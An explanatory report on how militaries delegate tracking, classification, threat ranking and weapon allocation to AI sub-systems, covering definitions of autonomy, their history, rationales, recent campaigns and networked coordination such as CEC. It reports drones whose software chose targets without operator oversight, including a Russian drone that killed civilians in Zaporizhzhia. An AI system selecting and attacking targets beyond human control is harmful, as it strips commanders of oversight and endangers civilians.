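# Delegating intermediate decisions to military AI sub-systems, and the operator trust and human control this requires

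## What decisions do militaries delegate to sub-systems?

Many smaller decisions come between a commander's order and the firing of a weapon. A crew or its equipment has to decide where to point a sensor, whether two radar echoes come from one aircraft or two, what kind of aircraft each one is, and which weapon to use against it. Armed forces began handing such decisions to machines during the Second World War, and they now hand some of them to artificial intelligence (AI). Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned the last decision, whether to fire, but the earlier ones matter too because they determine the options available to the person who fires.

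A sub-system is a component, such as a tracker, a classifier or a route planner, that has its own function within a larger military system. The larger system may consist mostly of people, as Mark McCallum (2019) points out in The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence. A headquarters that relies on a single program to sort its incoming reports has an autonomous sub-system, even if officers do everything else. An intermediate decision comes between the commander's order and the use of force, and affects what happens next. Delegating such a decision means letting a sub-system make it within set limits, without a person confirming each result. The limits may be narrow (a band of speeds) or wide (a stretch of sea and a list of ship types). The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system during the mission, as distinct from the commander, who orders the mission.

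Intermediate decisions are part of the targeting process, which runs from finding an object to attacking it and assessing the result. Soldiers often call this process the kill chain. Intermediate decisions come after the mission order, which states the aim, the area and the rules for using force, and before the engagement decision, which is the choice to use force against a particular target. The time between the two varies enormously. The human-factors researcher Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that a planned strike may occupy hundreds of people for months. A ship under missile attack goes through a similar sequence in a minute or two.

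### A warship facing several missiles

Suppose a frigate is escorting a supply ship when six anti-ship missiles come over the horizon from two directions. The frigate already has orders to protect both ships and engage anything hostile within a given distance. Navies publish little about exactly how crew and software divide the work, and the split varies from ship to ship, but the defence requires five steps on any ship.

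The radars first measure distance and bearing, while an infrared camera and a receiver that picks up the missiles' own radars measure only bearing. Software combines these measurements into tracks. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. The tracker predicts where each known object should be at the next measurement, compares the new data with its predictions, and either assigns each measurement to an existing track or opens a new track. Wartime radar crews did this by hand on plotting boards. On a modern ship, an operator may delete a track that looks false or join two that seem to follow the same object, but nobody confirms each match. A mistake here affects every later step. If two missiles fly close together and the tracker joins them, the display shows the crew five missiles when six are approaching.

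The next step is to classify the track. An officer could weigh its speed, height, heading and radar emissions, and whether its transponder answers an identification signal. With enough time, the officer could also call the aircraft by radio. Software usually applies rules to the same evidence and assigns a label, which the officer can change.

The ship then has to rank its threats. *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (Pilling, 2015), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, defines threat evaluation as working out whether an object intends harm and ordering objects by the threat they pose. A person could infer intent from the wider situation, such as a warning the day before or an exercise that a neighbouring navy had announced. Software uses proxies for intent, such as time to impact and how close the object will pass to the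 ship. An officer might also move a missile up the list because it is heading for a supply ship that cannot defend itself.

The fourth step is to assign interceptors to threats, which Pilling calls weapons allocation. The frigate carries a limited number of missiles and can guide only some of them at once. An officer could pair weapons with threats by judgement and hold a few back for a second wave. When there are six threats and only seconds to decide, software normally proposes the pairs by solving an optimisation problem.

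The last decision is when to fire. An early shot leaves time for another if it misses, while a later one may have a better chance of hitting. Software calculates the window. The operator may then approve each launch, or may have switched on a mode in which the system launches by itself unless someone stops it. The American ship-defence system Aegis and the ground-based Patriot have both had such modes since the 1980s, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He explains the modes as a response to raids too large for human operators to handle, and adds that both systems can return quickly to human control.

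If a missile gets past a ship's other defenses, a close-in gun can fire at it in the final seconds before impact. Schraagen describes two of these guns, Phalanx and Goalkeeper, which engineers developed in the 1970s without any AI. Operators switch the gun on and set minimum and maximum values for features such as an object's speed and angle of approach. The gun then searches for, detects, tracks and fires at any object that fits this profile, including a friendly one.

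### Four functions, and where the operator stands

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that automation can take over four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can set each function independently, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. On the frigate, steering a radar beam towards a faint echo is gathering information. Merging returns, classifying tracks and most of the ranking are analysis. Pairing interceptors with missiles is choosing what to do, and launching the interceptors is doing it. A ship can automate the first three functions almost completely and leave the launch to an officer.

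A second set of terms describes the human's role in the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that a machine repeats. In Pilling's definitions, a human is in the loop if the machine must wait for approval before it takes a significant action, usually to target, engage or fire. With a human on the loop, the machine acts without approval while a person stands by to countermand bad decisions. With the human out of the loop, the machine carries out its decisions without oversight. Even specialists use these terms loosely. The same glossary describes "supervised autonomy" as having a human *outside* the loop who monitors the system in order to override it, which most writers would call on the loop.

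People generally apply these phrases to a whole weapon, which is misleading because the operator's role can differ from step to step. The frigate's operator who approves every launch is in the loop for that step. The same operator is on the loop for classification, free to correct a label but not required to confirm it, and in practice out of the loop for merging radar returns. A navy could truthfully say that the ship has a human in the loop, but this would describe only one of the five steps. An article by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, likewise notes that identifying, tracking and firing may each involve a different amount of human input in weapons generally.

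Pilling distinguishes "adjustable autonomy", in which a person decides which tasks go to the computing sub-systems, from "adaptive autonomy", in which the software allocates tasks to the person. A military system can shift from the first towards the second without anyone intending it. For example, if a display alerts the officer only to tracks that the classifier could not label, the classifier determines what the officer works on.

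### The American definition of an autonomous weapon

The most widely used official definition also attaches one label to a whole system. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once someone activates it, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 edition said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new edition drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning changes little.

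Beside this category the directive sets another, the semi-autonomous weapon system, which engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific group means a particular flight of aircraft or a particular formation of tanks; "tanks of this model" would be too general. The directive then lists what software may do without changing a weapon's semi-autonomous status. It may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot, and guide the weapon in at the end. That is nearly the whole kill chain. (Ranking candidates *before* the operator selects among them is not on the list in so many words, though it is hard to see how software could cue targets without some ranking.)

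Under the definition, the frigate's weapon system is semi-autonomous while the operator picks each target for engagement. It becomes autonomous, of the sub-type that the directive calls operator-supervised, when an officer switches on the automatic mode. The tracker, the classifier, the ranking and the pairing of weapons run exactly the same way in both modes, so switching modes does not correct an error such as the tracker merging two missiles into one.

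The definition excludes many systems. The Council on Foreign Relations lists "fire-and-forget" bombs, drones as such, and even loitering munitions, which circle until there is a good moment to strike, provided that a person chose the target beforehand. The directive also exempts unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. On a plain reading, it therefore does not cover a headquarters program that searches drone video and nominates buildings for attack, unless the program counts as part of a weapon. The classification matters because a purely semi-autonomous weapon needs no special review by senior officials.

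Critics have questioned the word "select". In the Future of Life Institute's article, the researcher Heather Roff asked whether it means anything more than "detect". The directive's glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target or specific group "for engagement", which helps a little but leaves open how much of the identifying a person must do. Schraagen finds that "select" can refer either to a system picking out an object to attack after activation or to people programming, earlier, the features that a target must have. Since people do this programming for both loitering munitions and guided missiles, he concludes that the two differ less than the definition implies and that both remain under human control. Someone does always set the criteria, but a programmer who enters the radar signature of an air-defence vehicle does not know which vehicle will match it or what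 will be next to that vehicle at the time, whereas a person who picks out a specific target at least has a chance to find out.

The directive's wording may change, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to take account of AI's growing abilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September, followed by annual reviews. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive over rewriting it. Participants in the debate still don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

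### Delegation before machine learning

This delegation predates AI in its present sense. CNAS starts its history in May 1943 with the Mk-24 "Fido", an American air-dropped torpedo that used underwater microphones to locate a German submarine and steer towards it. In the late 1950s the United States built SAGE, a computer network for continental air defence. It took in reports from radars around the edge of the country, generated tracks automatically, and showed operators which defences were close enough to intercept. The operators then gave the order. Later versions could send updates directly to the interceptors, so sub-systems were already passing results to one another without a person in between, a practice that now draws attention.

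With two-stage munitions, militaries went further and delegated the choice of individual targets. The CBU-105, which the US Air Force used in Iraq in 2003, flies to a group of vehicles that a person selected and releases 40 small warheads over up to 15 acres. Each warhead uses laser and infrared sensors to find an armoured vehicle and then attacks it, so the weapon makes up to 40 separate choices within seconds. US policy still classes it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group.

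Other weapons searched for targets that no one had picked out. The CAPTOR mine of 1979 was anchored in deep water, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It behaved like an autonomous weapon but does not officially count as one, because the directive excludes mines. LOCAAS, a small missile from the years after the 1991 Gulf War, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials feared it would hit the wrong things as the search grew longer or wider. Work presents this history as eight decades of safe and reliable use. But his strongest cases come from tightly confined settings. CAPTOR operated where there were no civilian objects, and LOCAAS, which had the widest search on land, never entered service.

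### What learned classifiers and AI agents change

The older search weapons compared objects with a library of approved target signatures, which engineers had entered, and did not attack anything that matched none of them. For a learned classifier, developers instead supply thousands of labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. Developers never write down what distinguishes a tank from a lorry, and they cannot simply read the rule from those numbers afterwards. Unless its designers add a way to decline, the classifier will also assign one of its labels to an object unlike anything in its training. CNAS expects the newer methods to tell targets apart better than the old ones did, but warns that they are brittle in unexpected circumstances.

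Learning systems also complicate how armed forces decide that something is fit for use. McCallum writes in The Forge that in military aviation, engineers are responsible for the aircraft and a separate chain is responsible for keeping the crew trained and current. A learning system is a machine that has been trained, so it falls under both. McCallum argues that defence organisations will need new authorities to approve training and test data, and will need to regularly re-test any system that keeps learning in service. Schraagen doubts that commanders would accept a weapon that keeps learning in service, because one that rewrote its own rules would be too unpredictable to trust.

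AI agents work out the steps in the chain themselves. An agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes a task in ordinary words, breaks it into steps and calls on other software to carry them out. On the frigate, engineers fixed the five steps and their order years before the attack. An agent that assembles a target file decides as it goes which database to search, which of two conflicting reports to leave out, and when it has enough information to stop. These are also intermediate decisions, and it is hard to set a limit on each beforehand because no one has listed them.

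The Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to support battle management and targeting, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Two months earlier, it had revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The new text describes current practice as a human initiating actions, but anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the operator from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official did not say which decisions count as critical, and an agent can gather, discard and rank a lot of material before anyone selects a target.

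## Why do militaries delegate these decisions?

Armed forces and their suppliers give five main reasons for delegating decisions to software. An attack may leave people too little time to act, sensors collect more data than staff can read, jamming cuts the link to the operator, there are too few operators, and a rival may automate first. All five reasons support delegating some of the work of finding, tracking and sorting targets. They differ much more in how strongly they support delegating the decision to attack.

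### Short reaction times

The argument from speed is clearest for a ship under missile attack. In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Montgomery (2019) imagines an American destroyer passing within 12 nautical miles of Fiery Cross Reef, a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea. Missiles approach at three times the speed of sound. The captain has set the ship's Aegis system to wait for an operator's permission, as is normal in peacetime. When the alarm calls the crew to battle stations, fewer than five seconds remain, and the missiles hit the ship.

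The story is fiction, but anyone can check the time available. If the missiles come from the reef itself, they have at most 12 nautical miles, or 22.2 km, to fly. Mach 3 near the surface of the sea is about 1.02 km per second, so the flight lasts

22.2 km ÷ 1.02 km/s ≈ 22 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of this. Suppose the ship has to destroy a missile at least 5 km away to stay clear of the debris, and its interceptor needs 6 seconds to fly that far. The missile reaches the 5 km mark after about 17 seconds, so the ship must launch the interceptor within 11 seconds. If the radar and tracker take 3 seconds to establish a track, the crew has 8 seconds left. An officer has to read the alert (2 or 3 seconds), report to the captain and hear the answer (4 or 5), and release the weapon (1 or 2), which takes 7 to 10 seconds in total. These step times are illustrative guesses, but even with shorter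 times the ship gets one shot and probably cannot fire a second if the first misses.

A more powerful radar would add little time, because the curve of the earth hides a missile flying 5 metres above the water until it is about 28 km from a radar mounted 20 metres up. At Mach 3, the missile covers that distance in 27 seconds. The missile's speed matters far more. Many older anti-ship missiles fly at about Mach 0.8, and by the same calculation people would have 54 seconds against one of those instead of 8.

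Nobody can confirm the track, its label, its rank, the choice of interceptor and the launch in 8 seconds. Speed therefore justifies delegating the first four steps, even if the captain wants to approve every shot. When several fast missiles arrive together, it also justifies delegating the launch, and a person then makes the decision earlier, by switching on the automatic mode. This is a good case for letting a machine decide to fire, but a narrow one, because the target is an uncrewed object already flying at the ship.

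The main objection to automatic mode, also present in Montgomery's story, is that China could mistake an accidental launch for an attack. The navy restrains its crews in these waters for that reason. A ship in automatic mode would run that risk on every passage to be ready for a rare attack. Montgomery still thinks policy-makers have overestimated how much time crews will have, and that automation could improve both self-defence and compliance with the law if people learned to trust it.

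Planning an attack takes minutes or hours, and the US Air Force has tried to measure how much software speeds it up in experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, with software that developers had written in about a week. According to the initial analysis, reported by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, crews with the software made decisions seven times faster on average. The software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors similar to people's.

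In the second experiment, that July, seven development teams worked on a narrower task: choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The developers first watched crews work unaided, then built tools and compared crews with and without them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than people alone, and was about as accurate as they were. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than an officer could read, so a crew using such a tool would also have to delegate the ranking of the answers to software.

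In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and a set of AI tools each drew up courses of action, which are plans for problems such as an air strike or the protection of a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that people took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable. Henley also quotes a colonel's figure of "up to 90% faster", but a fall from 19 minutes to under one would be about 95%, so the figures may come from different comparisons.

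The gap in quality is less impressive than it looks because it compares the best of several tools with people in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their training and an hour to solve them. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for the real networks and data. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written briefings into a form its software could process. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

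The Air Force also helped evaluate its own work. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the service's research laboratory, collected the data on operators in the second experiment and was a partner in the third. The speed advantage is large enough to be credible even if the experiments overstated it, but the accuracy figures need an independent test with experienced planners on familiar problems.

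DASH supports delegating the drafting of plans and the matching of weapons to targets, but gives no reason to delegate the decision to attack. An officer who gets a usable plan in one minute saves 18 minutes and could spend them checking it. Whether officers would use the time this way or be asked for more plans depends on the headquarters.

### Too much data and too many targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video than its analysts could watch. Much of it was ignored, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The first version used computer vision to search the video for possible militant hideouts. Palantir has since turned it into the Maven Smart System, which combines radar, satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications into one picture and recommends targets and ways to attack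 them.

The system's biggest test so far came in Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to the military statements collected in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). Many accounts credit AI with this pace. Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*, relaying The Washington Post, describes Maven, together with the language model Claude from the company Anthropic, as suggesting targets, supplying coordinates and ranking them by importance. An unnamed source said that this had turned weeks of planning into real-time operations. (By May the Pentagon had barred Anthropic and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it.)

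Officials have confirmed AI's general role. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that Maven also picked the friendly unit best placed to strike and generated the plan of attack, including the munitions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds and that humans would always decide what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not identify the systems. These accounts come from officials, a vendor's event and an anonymous source, and outsiders have no records to check them against.

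Advance planning could also explain the first day without AI. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this particular set of targets, according to Sentinel Assam's *US strikes 1000 Iran targets in Operation Epic Fury*. The later counts fit his description. They come from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, a White House tally that Klare reports, and two fact sheets from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign: *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). The daily averages are calculated from rounded totals.

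| End of day | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 2 | more than 1,250 | about 250 |
| 13 | about 6,000 | about 430 |
| 29 | more than 11,000 | about 310 |
| 38 | more than 13,000 | about 220 |

The pace dropped by roughly three-quarters on the second day, as one would expect if commanders had started with a prepared list. The hundreds of targets a day that followed are better evidence of Maven's effect, since according to Klare it can process damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. But the supply of aircraft and bombs also limits how many targets an air force can strike, and no one has published a comparison with the same campaign run without the software.

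The strongest objection is that sorting intelligence faster does not make it better. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary finding by Central Command that its maps did not yet show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Officials told The New York Times that human error was the likely cause and that new technology was unlikely to be to blame. Klare considers AI's part in the strike unclear. The case does not show that Maven made a mistake, but a system that uses an outdated map will pass the error along quickly, and somebody needs time to catch it.

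Whether officers have time to check each target depends mostly on staffing. Half an hour on each of 1,000 targets comes to 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 officers, which is not a lot for a campaign that took months to plan. The volume of data is a good reason to let software search video, merge reports and propose an order of priority, but not to drop the human check on each target, especially for buildings, which will not move during the check.

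### Broken communications

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and both sides in Ukraine jam such links heavily, so engineers have moved some decisions onto the drone itself. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, described the usual arrangement to Business Insider, as reported in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*. The operator finds and marks a target, and the drone's software then keeps it in view and corrects the course until impact, even if the video or command link fails. Some drones also navigate without satellite positioning by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps, but neither the tracking software nor the navigation software chooses what to attack.

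The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a Ukrainian strike drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose its signal in a steep dive because the antenna no longer points the right way. Zhluktenko describes the Hornet as finishing an attack on a target chosen by an operator. But Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes an analyst who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them. If the analyst is right, software sometimes chooses the target instead of an operator.

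Two cases that became public in 2026 go further, and neither is fully confirmed. In June, New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said that around mid-2024 ten quadcopters flew to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut, searched it with on-board AI and attacked whatever they found. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian report on the claim, adds that the operators could neither see video nor intervene. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck in the area, but there is no recording of the attack.

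The evidence is therefore one manufacturer's claim. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that Ukraine prohibits AI from taking over the final stage of an attack. It also describes a lasting problem with such weapons, which is that they may leave no operator logs or video for investigators. The drones reportedly cut the link themselves. On this account, the testers wanted to try full autonomy, so the case is little help in judging how much autonomy jamming requires.

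The second case is better documented. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the evidence that The New York Times obtained from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drones flew in a group of about six. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none transmitted a radio signal. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars and held unencrypted images of the terrain. The experts said that the code showed which kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack. In their interpretation, a person sent the drone to the petrol station and the software picked the propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled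 drone* reports that the drone reached neither because it failed to get around a nearby building.

The deaths are beyond doubt, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered modules were its own. But the reporters photographed modules from two other drones that had failed to explode, and the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that caused the deaths. A missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering at the end, but a drone could also fly to fixed coordinates without an operator. The conclusion that software chose the target depends on the code, which only Ukrainian experts are known to have examined. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, still calls this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians.

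Jamming is a strong reason to delegate navigation, tracking and the last seconds of flight towards an object that a person has marked. It is a weaker reason to delegate the choice of target, because designers have alternatives. A drone that loses its link can break off the attack, and both armies fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, though the cable limits their range. The argument for delegating target choice applies mainly to moving vehicles deep behind the front, which nobody could have marked before the link was lost, and not to a petrol station in a city.

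### Too few operators

Ukraine has a smaller army than Russia and too few people to give every drone a pilot's full attention from launch to impact. In the same Ukrainian report, Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone company Frontline Robotics says autonomous functions are meant to let one operator control more drones, as well as to defeat jamming. His company sells drones, but his reasoning is sound enough, because a pilot who spends most of a mission flying to the area could hand that part to software and attend to several aircraft. Some existing programs already let one person command a mixed fleet.

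Ukraine's work on intercepting enemy drones shows how much can be delegated while a person still chooses the target. The defence ministry claims to have technology that automates up to 95% of the process, with the operator picking the target and the system doing the rest. This is an official figure, and it is unclear what the 95% refers to. But in the arrangement the ministry describes, the shortage of people justifies delegating almost everything except the decision to attack.

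Militaries have achieved a great deal with remotely piloted drones without delegating further decisions. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and Meduza reports that until now armies have used machine vision at scale only after an operator has chosen the target. A shortage of operators would force militaries to delegate the final decision only if so many drones found targets at once that nobody could look at each one. The number of vehicles one person can supervise has to be measured, and it varies widely with the task.

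### Fear of a faster rival

The remaining reason is what an enemy might do. Small Wars Journal describes this as escalation: if one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences. It adds that states may adapt before they have proof, so even an unconfirmed story such as Kokhanovskyy's can influence what armies buy. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

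The United States has begun to reorganise around this concern. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, arguing that the pace of war was changing faster than the process that supports it. According to the retired Australian general Mick Ryan's (2026) summary of the founding memorandum, Project Agincourt will combine the Pentagon's existing drone programmes into the new command, which will have its own personnel, budget and power to buy equipment. The Pentagon wants it in place by 1 October 2027 and has to work with Congress on the legislation. The command will support the regional commands that fight wars. Ryan describes no change to who may decide to attack, but an organisation with its own money and career paths will have an interest in fielding more autonomous systems.

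American officials can point to similar developments elsewhere. In its 2019 defence white paper the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", meaning warfare built around AI. This forecast is about war in general and doesn't specify which decisions a Chinese commander may hand to software. The evidence on Russia comes more from wreckage than from doctrine. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, a Greek report, relays a CSIS analysis according to which Russia is gradually moving towards more autonomy in navigation, recognition and target selection. Bondar adds that this is not full autonomy at every stage.

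A government that fears falling behind its rivals can cite that fear as a reason to delegate any decision, from sorting video to killing people. The other reasons apply to particular decisions. A ship's captain, for example, can calculate that there is no time to confirm a track. Rivalry also reinforces itself, because each side treats the other's precautions as evidence of a race.

The fear makes most sense if the faster side usually wins, which recent campaigns only partly support. In the third DASH experiment, drawing up courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step took 19 minutes (the experiment did not measure the others), cutting one to a minute would shorten the process from 247 minutes to 229, or about 7%. Software may speed up the other steps too, but the slowest remaining step will limit how fast the whole process can go.

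Software often cannot speed up that step. Epic Fury could not begin until the president authorised it, however quickly Maven could rank targets. At Minab the problem was intelligence that nobody had updated, and a faster strike would only have left less time to notice the error. Munitions can also be the limit. In the winter of 2023–24 Ukrainian gunners rationed shells while the US Congress spent months debating an aid package, and they often had more targets than they had shells to fire. Speed matters most when the enemy sets the deadline, as with a missile in flight or a mobile launcher that is about to drive away.

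## How do military systems coordinate without a person between them?

When three ships have seconds to stop the same group of missiles, they need a shared count of the missiles and a plan for which ship shoots at which one. Officers talking over a radio are too slow for this, so the ships' systems exchange data and divide tasks without a person approving each exchange, which is called autonomous coordination. The US Navy automated the exchange of radar data in the 1990s. Newer software also divides tasks among groups of drones, and some of it works out the tasks from a spoken order.

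### A shared picture

Suppose two ships track the same aircraft and send each other its position. Each radar makes small errors, so the two positions differ, and software has to decide whether they show one aircraft or two. A simple statistical test divides the distance between the positions by the expected error in that distance. If the radars' typical errors are 100 and 200 metres, the expected error is √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224 metres. Positions 300 metres apart then differ by 1.3 times the expected error, which could easily be chance, and software with a limit of 3 would treat them as one aircraft. If better radars had typical errors of 30 and 40 metres, the expected error would be only 50 metres. The same 300-metre gap would be six times that, so the software would keep two tracks.

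After matching the positions, the software averages them, giving more weight to the more accurate radar. A radar with half the error gets four times the weight. In the first case, the combined position lies 60 metres from the more accurate radar's report and 240 metres from the other. Its typical error is about 89 metres, smaller than either radar's alone. Real trackers also compare height and speed, but they depend on the same two settings, which are the error engineers expect from each radar and the limit. The software splits one aircraft into two tracks if the limit is too strict, and merges two aircraft flying close together if it is too loose.

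The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) coordinates a group of ships and aircraft without a person between them. It came from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. During the Vietnam War, the laboratory had put instruments on destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin to see how well people tracked targets on radar screens. People could follow only a limited number of targets at once, according to *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (Bath, Boswell and colleagues, 2005), so the laboratory developed automatic trackers in the 1970s.

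Older data links carried finished tracks from ship to ship. CEC instead sends individual radar measurements of distance, bearing, elevation and sometimes speed towards or away from the radar. In the sequence Bath and colleagues describe, software on the ship that made the measurement uses a statistical test to match it to a track. A jam-resistant link then carries the measurement to every other member of the network, where a Kalman filter adds it to the track. This standard method predicts an object's position from its last position and velocity, then shifts the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. The more accurate the measurement, the larger the shift.

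The software has to convert a measurement from another ship into local coordinates before using it, which requires the ships to align their sensors very precisely. An error of 0.1 degrees in one radar's bearing shifts the measured position of an aircraft 50 km away by 87 metres, enough to cause errors in the matching test for an accurate radar. CEC corrects for these bearing errors continuously by comparing measurements from different radars.

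Every ship and aircraft runs the same algorithms on the same measurements, so each builds its own copy of the picture and no ship holds a master copy. The copies are nearly identical, with small differences due to delays and limited bandwidth. The laboratory explains in *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995) that each unit also uses synchronised atomic clocks to calculate the same radio transmission timetable independently. If a link breaks, all the units revise the timetable identically and send data around the gap. An operator on one ship starts the network and can shut it down, and no ship needs an extra operator.

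The shared picture also triggers actions. If a ship's own radar has not detected an object that others are tracking, and the track meets threat criteria set on that ship, the combat system can automatically point the radar at the spot. Because the location is already known, the radar can accept a fainter echo than in an ordinary search. A ship can also fire at a target that its own radar never detects, using another ship's measurements to guide the missile. The laboratory calls this "essentially transparent" to operators, meaning that they do nothing differently. Operators can open a display that shows a track's history and which sensors contributed to it.

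CEC can also classify tracks. An operator on the ship that controls the network may enter identification rules, based on factors such as speed, distance from borders and airways, and replies to identification signals, and every unit applies them. But the Navy did not automate identification as fully as tracking. As of 2005, according to Bath and colleagues, automatic identification systems generally provided input for a final human decision, and an official review of the 2003 Iraq campaign had called for more human involvement in identification. They explain the difference by noting that people can use information that nobody has expressed mathematically, such as a voice report of a roadblock, whereas matching radar echoes mostly requires arithmetic.

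The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) has been in service since 1998. The U.S. Navy's *CEC* (2021) says it links ships, aircraft and Marine Corps units, and NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, calls it a cornerstone of Aegis. The detailed accounts of how well it works come from the laboratory that invented it. A less favourable Pentagon test report from the mid-2000s, *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, said that problems connecting CEC to ships' combat systems and other data links still kept operators from getting its full benefit.

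The US Army's counterpart is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), made by Northrop Grumman. It connects radars and launchers that previously worked in fixed sets, such as a Patriot battery with its own radar. In an exercise at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, it kept tracking targets when individual sensors could not, according to a company announcement reported in Shephard Media's *Northrop’s IBCS tested in joint environment*. In a test described in ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance* (2025), IBCS and a new Army radar tracked and classified a target standing in for an enemy aircraft or cruise missile. IBCS then calculated how to engage it, and a Patriot interceptor destroyed it.

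Soldiers used IBCS to intercept two manoeuvring cruise missiles on 2 October 2025 (Sherman, 2025, *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*). How far the Army has fielded it is less clear. Northrop Grumman said that October that hardware was on its way to Europe and the Indo-Pacific, but in December its *IBCS Intercepts Cruise Missiles in Key Test* (2025) still described the system as one that "will be fielded". The first units were probably receiving equipment. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, had reported for fiscal year 2024 that its assessment had not changed since a classified report of March 2023, and that the Army still had to demonstrate that it had corrected the deficiencies in that report. The successful intercepts are good evidence that the mechanism works, but outsiders cannot tell what the deficiencies were.

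### Which interceptor goes to which threat?

With a shared picture, software can plan the defence of the whole group. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. The software looks for the plan with the smallest expected loss:

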